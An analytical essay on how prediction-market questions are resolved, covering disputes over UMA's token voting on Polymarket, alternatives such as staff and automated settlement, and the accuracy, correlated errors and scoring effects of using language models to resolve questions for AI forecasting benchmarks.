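The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* put the ten largest voters' holdings in 2025 at 6.5 million UMA, about 30% of the average turnout, which implies a turnout of nearly 22 million tokens. At the May 2026 price of 51 cents, a newcomer would have needed about $11 million to outvote everyone else, and probably more, because buying on that scale would push up the price. If the tokens then lost half their value, the newcomer would need more than 6 million contracts bought at 10 cents each to make a profit, and it would be hard to find that many sellers. But if the other voters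 were split 55 to 45, a tenth as many tokens and contracts would be enough.

Critics often exaggerate the temptation to manipulate an outcome by comparing the value of all UMA tokens, $95 million in mid-2025, with the $242 million that people traded in one market. Trading volume overstates the money at stake because it counts a contract again each time it changes hands. The more serious risk comes from people who already own large blocks of tokens and don't have to buy any.

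In theory, bribery can be cheaper still. A briber could promise to repay anyone who votes no and ends up in the minority for the penalty and the missed reward, plus a little extra. Voting no would then pay at least as well as voting yes, whatever the others did. If everyone reasoned this way, no would win and the briber would owe nothing. The scheme depends on voters trusting the promise.

### Three disputes

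In March 2025 Polymarket had a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with President Trump before April. The resolution source was official information from both governments, according to CryptoRank. Proposers submitted yes twice, and others challenged it both times. The best argument for yes was that a government can agree to a deal before signing it, and news reports suggested that a signing was near. The argument for no was that the governments were still discussing the terms and had not agreed. They signed a deal on 30 April.

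UMA's voters chose yes. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* blames one large token holder, who cast a substantial number of yes votes. A large vote doesn't by itself show the voter's motive, but the result is hard to reconcile with the stated source. Polymarket acknowledged that the market had resolved against its users' expectations and promised better monitoring, but refused refunds. Devor notes that it did refund traders in another case in which it publicly disagreed with UMA.

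The second dispute was about the meaning of "suit". A market would resolve to yes if Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, "is photographed or videotaped wearing a suit" between 22 May and 30 June 2025, according to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*. On 24 June he attended a NATO event in a matching jacket and trousers with a less traditional cut.

Supporters of yes pointed to the many news outlets that had called the outfit a suit. 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* noted that a community-run Polymarket account had also called it one. Supporters of no relied on UMA's ruling in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. A menswear expert told *Wired* that the clothes met the technical definition of a suit but that most people would not think of them as one.

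UMA's voters considered the question three times. According to PolymarketGuide's *Market Resolution and Response*, "no suit yet" won 92.74% of the voting power in the 25 June dispute and 93.76% in the 30 June dispute. In the last dispute, on 4 July, "no" won with 93.25% to 5.44% for "yes". Some traders accused large holders of manipulation, but UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, replied that there was no evidence of it. Majorities this large could equally mean that most voters sincerely thought the outfit was not a suit or that they expected the May ruling to stand and didn't want to lose part of their stake.

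More than 57% of the market's $242 million in trading took place in its last six days, after it should have settled. By then, what Zelenskyy had worn was already known, and traders were betting on the outcome of UMA's vote. A benchmark that compared forecasters with those prices would have been comparing them with predictions of that vote.

In the third dispute, voters agreed about the event but argued about when the news of it came out. Traders bet on whether Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy), which holds a large amount of Bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. Cross reports in *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* that the market would resolve to yes if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin by 11:59 PM ET" on that date. The sources for deciding this were the company's own information and blockchain data, with a consensus of credible reporting as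 a backup.

On 1 June Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 Bitcoin, for about $2.5 million, between 26 and 31 May. The market was still open, and the probability of yes rose to 81%. Polymarket then added a note to the rules: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The price of yes fell almost to zero. Two proposals to resolve the market as no were challenged, and in the final vote 98.6% of voting power supported no, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

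Supporters of "no" argued that nobody could have confirmed the sale by the deadline. A market needs a cut-off for evidence, because otherwise it could never safely resolve to "no", but the original rules didn't set one. One trader, who says he lost $500,000, pointed out that the market would have closed on 31 May if Polymarket had believed there was a cut-off. Polymarket's documentation also rules out clarifications that change a question's fundamental intent. "Yes" was the correct answer to the question as Polymarket first wrote it.

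The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) describes Polymarket as unable to override the voters, which is formally true. But Polymarket tells voters to consider its notes, and each voter expects the others to do so. In the Strategy and Trump–Xi disputes, a note from Polymarket was enough to decide the result.

### Voters who have bet on the outcome

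*Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises Osipovich and Kessler's analysis of UMA's voting records, which the *Wall Street Journal* published in May 2026. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power. At least 60% of active voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome, and UMA has no rule against this.

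Devor found voters with stakes far more often. In a random sample of 50 markets that UMA votes had resolved over four months, 36 had voters with active bets on that market, and all of those voters voted the way they had bet. The two analyses covered different periods and may have linked wallets to accounts in different ways, so the true share is uncertain, though clearly not negligible.

The perfect match between bets and votes doesn't prove that money influenced the voters, because a person who honestly thinks the answer is no will probably bet on no and vote no. A better test would compare these voters with voters who had no bet on the same question. If those with bets sided with the losing argument more often, or changed their votes after changing their bets, that would be evidence of influence.

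Polymarket replied to Devor that staking and penalties give voters strong reasons not to vote against a verifiable outcome, whatever bets they hold. But a penalty can't take more than the voter has staked. Someone with $10,000 in tokens and $50,000 riding on the outcome would profit by switching the result even if they lost every token. Lambur replied that the conflicted votes in Devor's sample had not changed any outcome. That is a good answer to the charge that these voters stole a result, but it doesn't address the concentration of votes or influence over other voters. Traders told DL News that a well-timed argument on Discord can sway a vote.

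Cross cites a Bloomberg analysis that also found voting to be concentrated. Over three years, nine wallets cast about half of the UMA tokens used to vote on Polymarket outcomes, and they almost always voted together and on the winning side. A group that large will usually win when it votes together, so its record of winning is not evidence of good judgement.

A service called UMA.rocks further concentrates voting power by paying token holders to hand over their votes. In spring 2026 it removed a prominent member, known as Scout, over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted to regularly voting on markets in which he had bets, and told the *Journal* that the only alternative was voters who had no conflict of interest but didn't understand the questions. He has a point, because people without a bet have little reason to study the rules of an obscure market, but paying them a fee would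 give them a reason.

Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the process "messy" and said that improvements are coming, but few have arrived. A project with Eigen Labs to improve or replace UMA was on pause by June 2026, according to the Bloomberg report. The Paypers reported that dispute votes might move to a planned Polymarket token, although the conflict of interest would remain if traders could hold it. In July a lawsuit alleged that the process was open to manipulation (Vigna, 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*). In October Polymarket was testing a new version of its software with interchangeable oracles, which could let it match the resolver to the type of question (Smith, 2026, *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets*).

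The old process was still operating in early December. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) describes a market on whether any Bitcoin would leave wallets thought to belong to the currency's inventor. The market had gone to final review after challengers objected to two proposals to resolve it as yes.

### Staff, committees and automatic settlement

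Kalshi, an exchange supervised by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, has the final say on all its markets. It settles disputes under rules it has filed with the regulator. A spokesperson told Devor that the company tries to prevent disputes by writing contracts that cover every possible event. Polymarket's separate US platform doesn't use UMA either.

When a company's staff decide disputed outcomes, users know who made the decision, and an unhappy trader can complain to a regulator or sue. Nobody can control the result by buying a majority of votes. But the same company writes the rules, earns fees from the trading and judges whether its own wording was clear. It may be reluctant to admit a mistake that would require refunds. Domer, a trader with almost twenty years' experience of prediction markets, told Devor that neither company has got resolution right.

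An exchange or a benchmark can reduce this conflict by having a review committee, rather than its staff, decide contested cases. The committee is useful only if its members didn't write the question, make the first decision or bet on the outcome. A committee of the question writer's colleagues will tend to read the rules as the writer meant them, but forecasters could see only the published wording.

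Hyperliquid, a crypto trading platform, has tried to remove judgement altogether. In markets it launched in May 2026, the computers that run its blockchain use automated news-feed software to settle each contract from a data source named in advance, with no vote and no second round. This suits prices and match results, but it would not have helped with the dispute over Zelenskyy's jacket. A contract will also settle wrongly if its data source is wrong.

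### How often people dispute outcomes

Most outcomes are not disputed. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, studied Polymarket markets created between January 2023 and May 2026. Of the 529,408 markets with a usable oracle log, 1,634 (0.31%) were challenged at least once. These accounted for 8.6% of the trading volume among markets with a usable log, so the average disputed market had about 30 times as much trading as the average undisputed one. The share falls to 5.8% if the total includes markets without a log, where disputes can't be seen. More people have a reason to challenge a large market, and large markets are often about politics and war, where the wording leaves more room for argument.

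Other counts differ because they measure different things. Polymarket told Devor that 0.21% of its markets had triggered a UMA vote in the past year. That figure leaves out disputed markets where the second proposal went unchallenged. In *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 4,334 disputes and 2,123,464 proposals up to September 2026, a dispute rate of about 0.20% per proposal. They counted each dispute and proposal separately, so a market that went to a vote would normally appear twice in both totals.

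The *Journal* counted more than 1,150 disputed markets in the first months of 2026, already more than in all of 2025. Market Briefs reports nearly 2,000 disputed contracts over a year, with about $5 billion at stake. That is more disputes than Mahrous and Di Pietro found in over three years. A third of their markets had no log, which explains part of the gap, but most of those markets were older, so some of it remains unexplained. Figures from both the *Journal* and Market Briefs show a rapid rise. Market Briefs puts UMA rulings at 230 in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier.

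The average rate is also a poor guide to the questions that people usually ask AI forecasters. Mahrous and Di Pietro found that it varied almost fiftyfold with the source of the outcome:

| Source of the outcome | Markets | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Price feed on a blockchain | 3,907 | 0.08% |
| Sports official | 212,163 | 0.15% |
| Financial data feed | 13,128 | 0.26% |
| The market's description alone | 126,708 | 0.66% |
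| No identifiable source | 12,746 | 1.01% |
| Entertainment-industry reference, such as a box-office tracker | 475 | 3.79% |

The last figure is based on only 18 disputes. The dispute rate was 1.64% for markets on whether a public figure or news outlet would mention a certain word. A benchmark that drew 250 questions from markets with a 1% dispute rate would have two or three disputes on average.

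Mahrous and Di Pietro then looked for features of the rules that were associated with disputes. They compared each disputed market with up to four undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. The clearest association was with reading difficulty, which they measured with a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Each additional US school grade of difficulty was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute, so rules written three grades higher would have almost double the odds.

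A separate model compared types of source, controlling for topic and quarter. Markets with no identifiable source had about five times the odds of a dispute as markets with a mechanical feed. The odds were 44% lower for markets with freely accessible sources than for those with no identifiable source, and 82% lower for markets with restricted sources, such as those behind a paywall. Restricted sources may have lower odds because people challenge less often when they can't check the answer, so this result doesn't show that they are the best sources.

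Rules with at least one clause for an unusual case, such as a postponement or a tie, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute as rules with none. Among rules that had such clauses, those that covered more cases had lower odds. Mahrous and Di Pietro think that writers add these clauses when they expect trouble, and that covering more cases helps prevent disputes. That is plausible, but the study shows only associations. Subjects that are hard to describe simply may also be the ones people argue about.

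These features can't identify which markets will end in a dispute. If a platform reviewed the 5% of markets that the researchers' model rated riskiest, it would find about 27% of future disputes, but fewer than 2% of the markets it reviewed would be disputed. For a benchmark with a few hundred questions, it is easier to review them all.

### Clearer questions and disinterested resolvers

Question writers can prevent many disputes by closing gaps in the wording. The Strategy market needed one deadline for the sale and another for the evidence. A better version would be: "Will Strategy sell any Bitcoin between 1 May and 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on 31 May 2026? The date of the sale counts, whenever the company discloses it. The resolver will decide on 30 June from the company's regulatory filings or, if these are unclear, from blockchain records. If neither shows a sale, the answer is no."

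If a question uses a word that requires judgement, it needs a test for whether the word applies. In June 2026 a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). The question's writer could have asked whether the two governments would sign a document with no expiry date. For Zelenskyy's suit, the test might be whether three out of five named newspapers called the outfit a suit in their own reports. That would be clearer, but it would give bettors a reason to pressure journalists, so a panel looking at photographs might be better when a lot of money is at stake. The ceasefire market that Wilhelm bet on needed a sentence saying whether an agreement with Lebanon's government would count.

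Before a question opens, its writer can ask a few people who didn't help draft the rules to apply them to several imagined outcomes, including awkward ones. If they disagree about how to decide any of these, the wording needs more work. The rules should not change once forecasters have answered. If a real gap appears, the organiser can publish a clarification, but one that reverses the natural reading of the question is unfair to everyone who relied on it. The organiser may then have to void the question, which removes it from everyone's score.

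Resolvers should have no bets on the outcome or on closely related markets, and should declare this in writing for each question. They shouldn't work for a company whose forecaster is being scored, or see any of the forecasts before they decide. Paying them a flat fee is better than rewarding them for agreeing with the majority. If they submit their decisions and reasons separately before any discussion, a confident colleague can't lead the others.

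A majority vote is more accurate when resolvers judge independently. If each of three resolvers is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right 97% of the time. With five resolvers, the figure is 99%. If they all copy one person, the majority will be right only 90% of the time, however many resolvers there are.

A benchmark that takes its questions from Polymarket can use the platform's outcome when nobody has challenged it and send disputed questions to its own panel, which decides from the rules as they stood when the forecasters answered. In the Strategy case, such a panel would have needed to read one regulatory filing and check two dates.

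## Using AI models to decide outcomes

FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, hired an expert to resolve 100 questions. Each took 13 minutes on average, even with AI help. At that rate, the company's full set of 1,499 questions would have taken about 325 hours. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company used language models to resolve the questions instead.

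An AI resolver typically works in four steps:

1. It searches the web, or a database named in the question, for evidence.
2. It checks when each source appeared and when the events in it took place. An article from January predicting a June ceasefire is not evidence that the ceasefire happened.
3. It applies the written rules, which can depart from common sense. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would be "out of power", which counted his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties". Read literally, half an hour in a stuck lift might qualify.
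4. It answers yes or no, or passes the question to a person because the evidence is missing or unclear. Some systems leave out this last option and force the model to choose.

Metaculus uses software to write and resolve the questions in MiniBench, a series of two-week bot tournaments with about 60 questions each. Metaculus (2026) expects the results to be slightly noisier than those of its main tournament. UMA has built a bot that recommends outcomes, mainly for Polymarket. According to UMA's *Experiment*, the bot at first published its recommendations on X alongside the work of human proposers, without submitting them to the oracle.

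Kalshi uses an AI agent at an earlier stage, to look for ambiguous wording in its contracts. The Paypers' *Kalshi develops AI agent to test prediction market contracts* gives the example of a market on whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call. The executive said "Warner Brothers", and Kalshi settled the market as "no".

### Agreeing with UMA's voters

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested whether models could reproduce UMA's rulings. They gave five models 259 resolved Polymarket markets that traders had disputed. The models could search the web but were instructed to use only information from before the ruling. Each model answered three times per market, and the researchers used its majority answer.

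| Model | Agreed with UMA's ruling | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

Agreement with contested votes is an imperfect measure of a model's accuracy, because the voters may be wrong. On the Ukraine mineral deal, for instance, a model that followed the market's stated source and answered no would be marked wrong in a test like this one, because UMA's voters chose yes. If UMA's rulings were correct 95% of the time, a model that agreed with 89.6% of them could have been right on anywhere from 84.6% to 94.6% of the questions, depending on how many of the voters' mistakes it shared.

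The agreement figures may also overstate how well the models did. Only the prompt enforced the time limit, so a search could have turned up a news story about the ruling itself. Wen and colleagues also don't report how often the voters chose no. If they did so in 80% of cases, a program that always answered no would have agreed with them more often than either version of GPT-4o did.

The researchers then asked four models to predict from a market's rules whether anyone would dispute it. Half of the 1,098 markets in this test had been disputed, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, at 57%, while GPT-4o was right 40% of the time. Wen and colleagues conclude that the wording of the rules matters little and that disputes mostly come from events in the world. The test is too narrow to support that conclusion, because it measured only what these models could do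 with twelve examples in a prompt. Mahrous and Di Pietro did find a link between hard-to-read rules and disputes, although it was too weak to predict which markets would be disputed.

### Pooling answers and debating them

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) used a better standard of truth, Kalshi's decisions on 1,189 questions. Most of those decisions were made by checking a named source rather than by a contested vote. The questions closed after April 2025, so the models were unlikely to have learned the outcomes in training. The models were DeepSeek V3, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model that is named GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables. For each question, all three received the same set of up to ten web sources and had to answer yes or no and state their confidence.

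Individually, the models were right 81% to 82% of the time. A simple majority vote was right 82.93% of the time, and a confidence-weighted vote was right 83.43%. The weighted vote got about 12 more questions right than the best single model, a gain small enough that it might be luck.

The three models tended to get the same questions wrong. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Llama was wrong on 19% of all questions, but on 77% of those that DeepSeek got wrong. If the three models' errors had been unrelated, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time.

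Some of this overlap came from the shared packet of sources. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, and all three models answered no. Another was whether the S&P 500 would rise above 6,699.99 during a period in 2025. The packet contained only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The models correctly noted that a forecast doesn't show what happened, but then answered no even though they had no evidence either way.

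A better search would not have prevented some other errors. One question asked whether a US budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The sources indicated cuts of about $825 billion, but none explicitly confirmed that the bill had become law. All three models answered no for that reason, but the correct answer was yes.

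Kota also tried a debate in which each model answered alone, read the other two models' reasoning and could then revise its answer. Accuracy was only 76.11%, which Kota attributes to confident but wrong models persuading the others. The thesis's figures don't support this explanation. Only 88 of 3,567 answers changed during the debate, with 45 going from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, and a net loss of two answers can't account for a fall of seven percentage points.

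From these figures, one can calculate that the models' accuracy was already only about 76% before they saw one another's reasoning, compared with 82% in the trial without debate. The instructions for that first answer differed between the two trials, which may explain the gap. Debate didn't help in this experiment, since the models were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one.

### Which answers to trust

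Agreement between the models was more useful as a warning than as a way to improve accuracy. Kota sorted the pooled answers by whether the models agreed and by whether their average confidence was above or below the median, 0.91:

| | Higher confidence | Lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three models agreed | 97.87% right (563 questions) | 75.42% right (415) |
| The models split two to one | 56.52% right (46) | 58.18% right (165) |

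An organiser could therefore accept the unanimous, high-confidence answers, which cover 47% of the questions, and send the rest to people. About 12 of the accepted answers would be wrong. Sending only the split votes would give people far fewer questions to review, but it would miss 114 of the majority vote's 203 errors, because those votes were unanimous.

Kota chose the confidence threshold using the same questions used to measure its accuracy, so it may work less well on new ones. A model's stated confidence can also fail to predict its actual error, as it did in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026), when researchers asked a leading model to judge dice whose true bias they knew. Before relying on a threshold, an organiser should test it on questions that people have already resolved.

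Accuracy also depends on the subject. The weighted vote was right on 92.9% of sports questions but only 66.1% of questions about cryptocurrencies and 58.0% of those about companies. Kota's models had to find cryptocurrency prices in news articles, which often gave a forecast or the price on another day. A program that looks up the price in a price feed would do better, and needs no language model. Polymarket traders almost never dispute markets that settle this way.

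Wen's and Kota's models are all at least a year old. In January 2026, Bosse and colleagues tested somewhat newer ones. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and resolved each question, and an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 stepped in when they disagreed. The hired expert checked 100 questions and found four errors. The researchers estimated the true error rate at about 5%, with a plausible range from 1.6% to 9.8%. This improves on Kota's 17% partly because the models were newer, but also because the agents could run their own searches and the researchers had kept only questions that an AI checker rated as almost certain to be resolvable.

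Two of the four errors were questions that the system should have voided. The expert judged that three of the 100 questions had no usable source, and the system voided one of them. Across all 1,499 questions it voided five, and Claude made all five decisions. The Gemini agents would have voided none, because they tended to accept a search result's summary without checking whether the rules allowed that source. By comparison, the organisers of a Metaculus bot tournament in spring 2026 voided 30 of 327 questions, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

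The agents also struggled to establish that something had not happened. A US attack on Greenland would be widely reported, so a lack of reports is good evidence that there wasn't one, but it means little when the question is whether the US Treasury added at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents found no reports that it had, and got that question wrong. The answer was in a database that agents have to search through a form, which most agents at the time could not do reliably.

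Today's best models are far more capable and probably make fewer of these mistakes, but nobody appears to have published a comparable test of them as resolvers. Their errors may also be no less correlated.

### When the forecaster and the resolver share a misreading

A 5% error rate in an AI resolver can be worse when it scores AI forecasters than in most other uses, where it adds modest noise. The resolver may run on the same model as one of the forecasters, or on a similar one. If both misread a question in the same way, the forecaster gets a good score for its mistake.

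Suppose a question asks whether the council of Harle will approve a new flood wall by 30 June, and the rules define approval as a vote to fund construction. Everyone expects the council to back the wall in principle in June and discuss the money in July, and that is what happens. The correct answer is no. One forecaster, Birch, reads the rules correctly and gives a 20% chance. Another, Alder, runs on a model that tends to treat a vote in principle as approval, so it gives 90%. The resolver runs on the same model as Alder and declares a yes. Alder gets a Brier score of 0.01 and Birch gets 0.64, instead of 0.81 and 0.04.

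Suppose this happens on five questions out of 100, and on the other 95 Birch averages 0.10 and Alder 0.12. With correct outcomes, Birch would have the better average, 0.097 against Alder's 0.155. In the published scores, Alder leads with 0.115 against Birch's 0.127, even though the resolver was right on 95% of the questions. Errors unrelated to how either forecaster read the questions would have been much less likely to reverse the ranking.

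FutureSearch's test had this kind of overlap, since Gemini 3 Pro resolved most of the questions and was also the top forecaster, with a Brier score of 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5. If the two forecasts were 30 percentage points apart on a question, a wrong outcome in Gemini's favour would improve its score on that question by 0.6 relative to GPT-5's. Nearly 40 such errors would be needed to produce the whole lead. The expert's check implies about 60 errors in the full set, but half of those would be questions that should have been voided, and some of the rest would have favoured GPT-5. Shared errors could have inflated Gemini's lead, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

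Training can create the same problem even if the forecaster and the resolver are different models. If a developer trains a forecaster on an AI resolver's decisions, the forecaster will learn to predict that resolver's mistakes. A different resolver should therefore decide the test outcomes. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), a study of how to measure models' uncertainty, used a Qwen model to label the training answers and a Llama model to label the test answers.

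### Keeping the resolver independent

The simplest safeguard is to choose a resolver from a developer whose models are not among the forecasters. This is hard on a broad benchmark such as Metaculus's, which runs all the major models as forecasters. An organiser can instead resolve every question with models from two or three developers and calculate the ranking separately from each model's outcomes. If a forecaster leads only when its own developer's model is the resolver, people should check the questions that change the ranking.

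Products with different names may run on the same model. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) points out that the 44 AI evaluators in one benchmark were built from a few underlying models given different instructions. Models from different developers can also share errors, as Kota's did, so this safeguard reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Like a human resolver, an AI model shouldn't see the forecasts or market prices. Otherwise it may lean towards the answer that everyone expects, which rewards forecasters for agreeing with the crowd. Kota reports that UMA's bot checks its answers against live Polymarket prices. This will catch some blunders, but it helps little in disputes like the one over Zelenskyy's suit, where traders were betting on the vote itself. If the resolver can search the web, the organiser also needs to block pages that publish the forecasts. Hiding this information doesn't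 help when the forecaster and the resolver misread the rules in the same way, since they can do that without seeing each other's answers.

People with a stake in an outcome may also publish misleading material, hoping an AI resolver will find it. Kota notes that models working from one shared set of sources would all see the same false report, but didn't test how they would respond. It helps to have each model search separately and to require the resolver to open the source named in the question instead of relying on a summary. Summaries can be wrong even when no one intends to mislead. CJR's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) describes AI-written timelines on Polymarket's site that cited nonexistent news stories.

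An organiser can set rules in advance for passing a question to people. Reasonable ones would cover any question where:

- the AI resolvers disagree, or one of them finds the evidence insufficient;
- the resolver could not open the source that the question names;
- the evidence all dates from before the deadline;
- the answer is no only because a search found nothing, and the event is one that the news might not have covered;
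- a forecaster that shares the resolver's underlying model gave a very different probability from the others, and the outcome favoured it.

The organiser has to apply the last rule because the resolver can't see the forecasts. The people who review these questions should not see the AI's answer until they have reached their own.

They should also check a random sample of the questions that none of these rules flagged, because models can all agree on a wrong answer. If 100 checks turn up no errors, the error rate among the unflagged questions is probably below 3%. Reviewing the 131 of FutureSearch's 1,499 questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed would take about 28 hours, and checking a random sample of 100 others would take another 22.

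## Correcting a track record for wrong and disputed outcomes

Every resolver makes some mistakes, and forecasters who lost will also dispute some correct outcomes. Whoever keeps the track record has to decide which outcomes to change, which to drop and how to score everyone in the meantime. Knowing how much a wrong outcome damages the record helps with these decisions, because the damage varies greatly between questions.

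### What one wrong outcome does

If a forecaster gives an event a 97% chance and it happens, the Brier score is 0.0009. If the resolver wrongly records the outcome as no, the score is 0.9409, about a thousand times worse. Ten such mistakes in 500 questions raise the forecaster's average by 10 × 0.94 / 500, or about 0.019.

Leading forecasters have often been no further apart than that. On ForecastBench, superforecasters led the best AI model by 0.026 in the July 2024 round and by 0.020 in October 2025. In early 2026 the lead was 0.017, which Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, equated with about a year of AI progress. The best AI systems have probably caught up since then, and the gaps between leading forecasters are now even smaller.

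A wrong outcome usually hurts both forecasters, though, so it changes the gap between them by less than it changes either score. Suppose two forecasters give the same event probabilities p and q. The first forecaster's Brier score minus the second's is

p² − q² if the outcome is no, and

(1 − p)² − (1 − q)² = p² − q² + 2(q − p) if it is yes.

Changing the outcome from no to yes therefore changes the difference by 2(q − p). If the two forecasts are the same, a wrong outcome has no effect on the difference. If they are 97% and 90%, a wrong outcome shifts it by 0.14, and about 60 such errors in 500 questions would produce a gap of 0.017. If they are 97% and 47%, nine errors are enough.

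An organiser can use this to decide what to recheck. Suppose one forecaster leads another by an average of 0.010 Brier points over 200 questions, or 2.0 points in total. The organiser lists the questions on which the leader was closer to the recorded outcome, starting with the largest disagreements. If the top two are disagreements of 60 and 50 percentage points, reversing those outcomes would cut the lead by 1.2 and 1.0 points, enough to change the ranking, so both are worth rechecking carefully. If it would take thirty reversals to change the ranking, a few undetected mistakes would not affect it.

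The same formula applies to ForecastBench's market questions, where each forecaster's score is relative to the market's. A forecaster that submitted the price used for this comparison would score zero even if the question was resolved wrongly. For any other forecaster, a wrong resolution shifts the score in proportion to the forecast's distance from the price. According to Dominus, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.083 on their 57 resolved market questions, against 0.100 for the market, a total lead of about one Brier point. Two wrong resolutions could account for all of that lead if the superforecasters had been 25 percentage points from the price on each question.

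### Why the logarithmic score is more fragile

Reversing an outcome changes a Brier score by at most 1, but the change in a logarithmic score has no upper limit. The logarithmic score changes by ln(f / (1 − f)), where f is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that really happened. If f is 97%, the change is 3.5.

Two forecasters who almost agree can receive very different scores. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. Under the log score, the bolder forecast gains an extra 0.009 if it is right and loses an extra 2.3 if it is wrong. Under the Brier score, their scores would differ by only 0.018 if the question resolved no. The log-score figures imply that a forecaster who is certain of an event should say 99.9% rather than 99% only if the chance that the question is mistakenly resolved no is below about 0.4%.

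Metaculus limits the damage from a wrong outcome by accepting only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%. On its Baseline scale, where a constant 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, scores on yes-or-no questions run from −897 to +99.9. One reversed outcome can lower a forecaster's score on a question by almost 1,000 points. Ten such reversals in 500 questions would lower the forecaster's average by 20 points, which is more than the site's average score of +13 as of November 2023.

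A wrongly recorded outcome matters most when two teams' scores are close. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists four quarterly comparisons, from mid-2024 to mid-2025, in which Metaculus's professionals led a team of the best bots by between 8.9 and 20 points per question. Suppose the teams forecast 100 questions, and on one of them one team says 99% and the other 90%. Recording the wrong outcome for that question would move the average difference by 2.4 points. That is small compared with a 20-point lead but nine times the 0.26 points that separated the teams in summer 2026.

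An organiser that wants to keep the logarithmic score can narrow the range of permitted probabilities. With a limit of 99%, a reversed outcome lowers a forecaster's score by at most 4.6, but a forecaster with good reason to say 99.9% gets no credit for the extra confidence.

### Predicting the resolver

Forecasters can respond to an unreliable resolver by changing what they report. Suppose the resolver declares the wrong outcome with probability e, whichever way the event turned out. If the event's true chance is p, the chance of a recorded yes is

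p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

A proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster for reporting the probability that the resolver will record a "yes", rather than the probability that the event will happen. Bosse and colleagues estimated that their AI resolver had a 5% error rate. At that rate, a forecaster who believes an event is 97% likely should report 92.3%, and one who is certain it will happen should report 95%.

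Under the Brier score, ignoring this advice worsens a forecaster's score by e²(1 − 2p)² per question on average. With a 5% error rate, that is at most 0.0025, which is still more than half of the 0.0047 that separated the leading AI system from the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions. The loss can be much larger under the logarithmic score. At the same error rate, a forecaster who correctly believes 99.9% and reports it scores 0.15 worse on average than one who reports 94.9%.

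Real errors are rarely symmetrical. An AI resolver may miss one event in ten because its search finds nothing, but never record one that didn't happen. The best report for an event with probability p is then 0.9p, so the forecaster should lower a 90% forecast to 81%, but a 10% forecast only to 9%.

People disagree about whether this is a skill or a fault in the scoring. In the discussion of *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*, one participant argues that disputes in 5% of markets are tolerable because traders can allow for the uncertainty in their prices. Another replies by imagining a security with a 95% chance of following Google's share price and a 5% chance of following the number of hairs on its chief executive's head. Traders could price that security too, but its price would be a worse guide to Google's value.

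Predicting how the resolver will rule is a skill for a trader, because the declared outcome determines who gets paid. Some of this skill is also part of good forecasting in general. Someone who notices that a question asks about a signed agreement, not just an announced one, has understood the question better than someone who misses it. But knowing how a group of token holders tends to vote, or which phrases a particular model misreads, doesn't help a customer who wants to know if a river will flood. A track record that rewards this knowledge overstates how useful the forecaster will be to that customer.

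Resolver errors also make a good forecaster look overconfident. If the resolver errs 5% of the time, events with a 97% chance of happening will be recorded as happening only 92.3% of the time. A customer who saw that calibration chart might adjust the forecaster's future numbers and make them worse.

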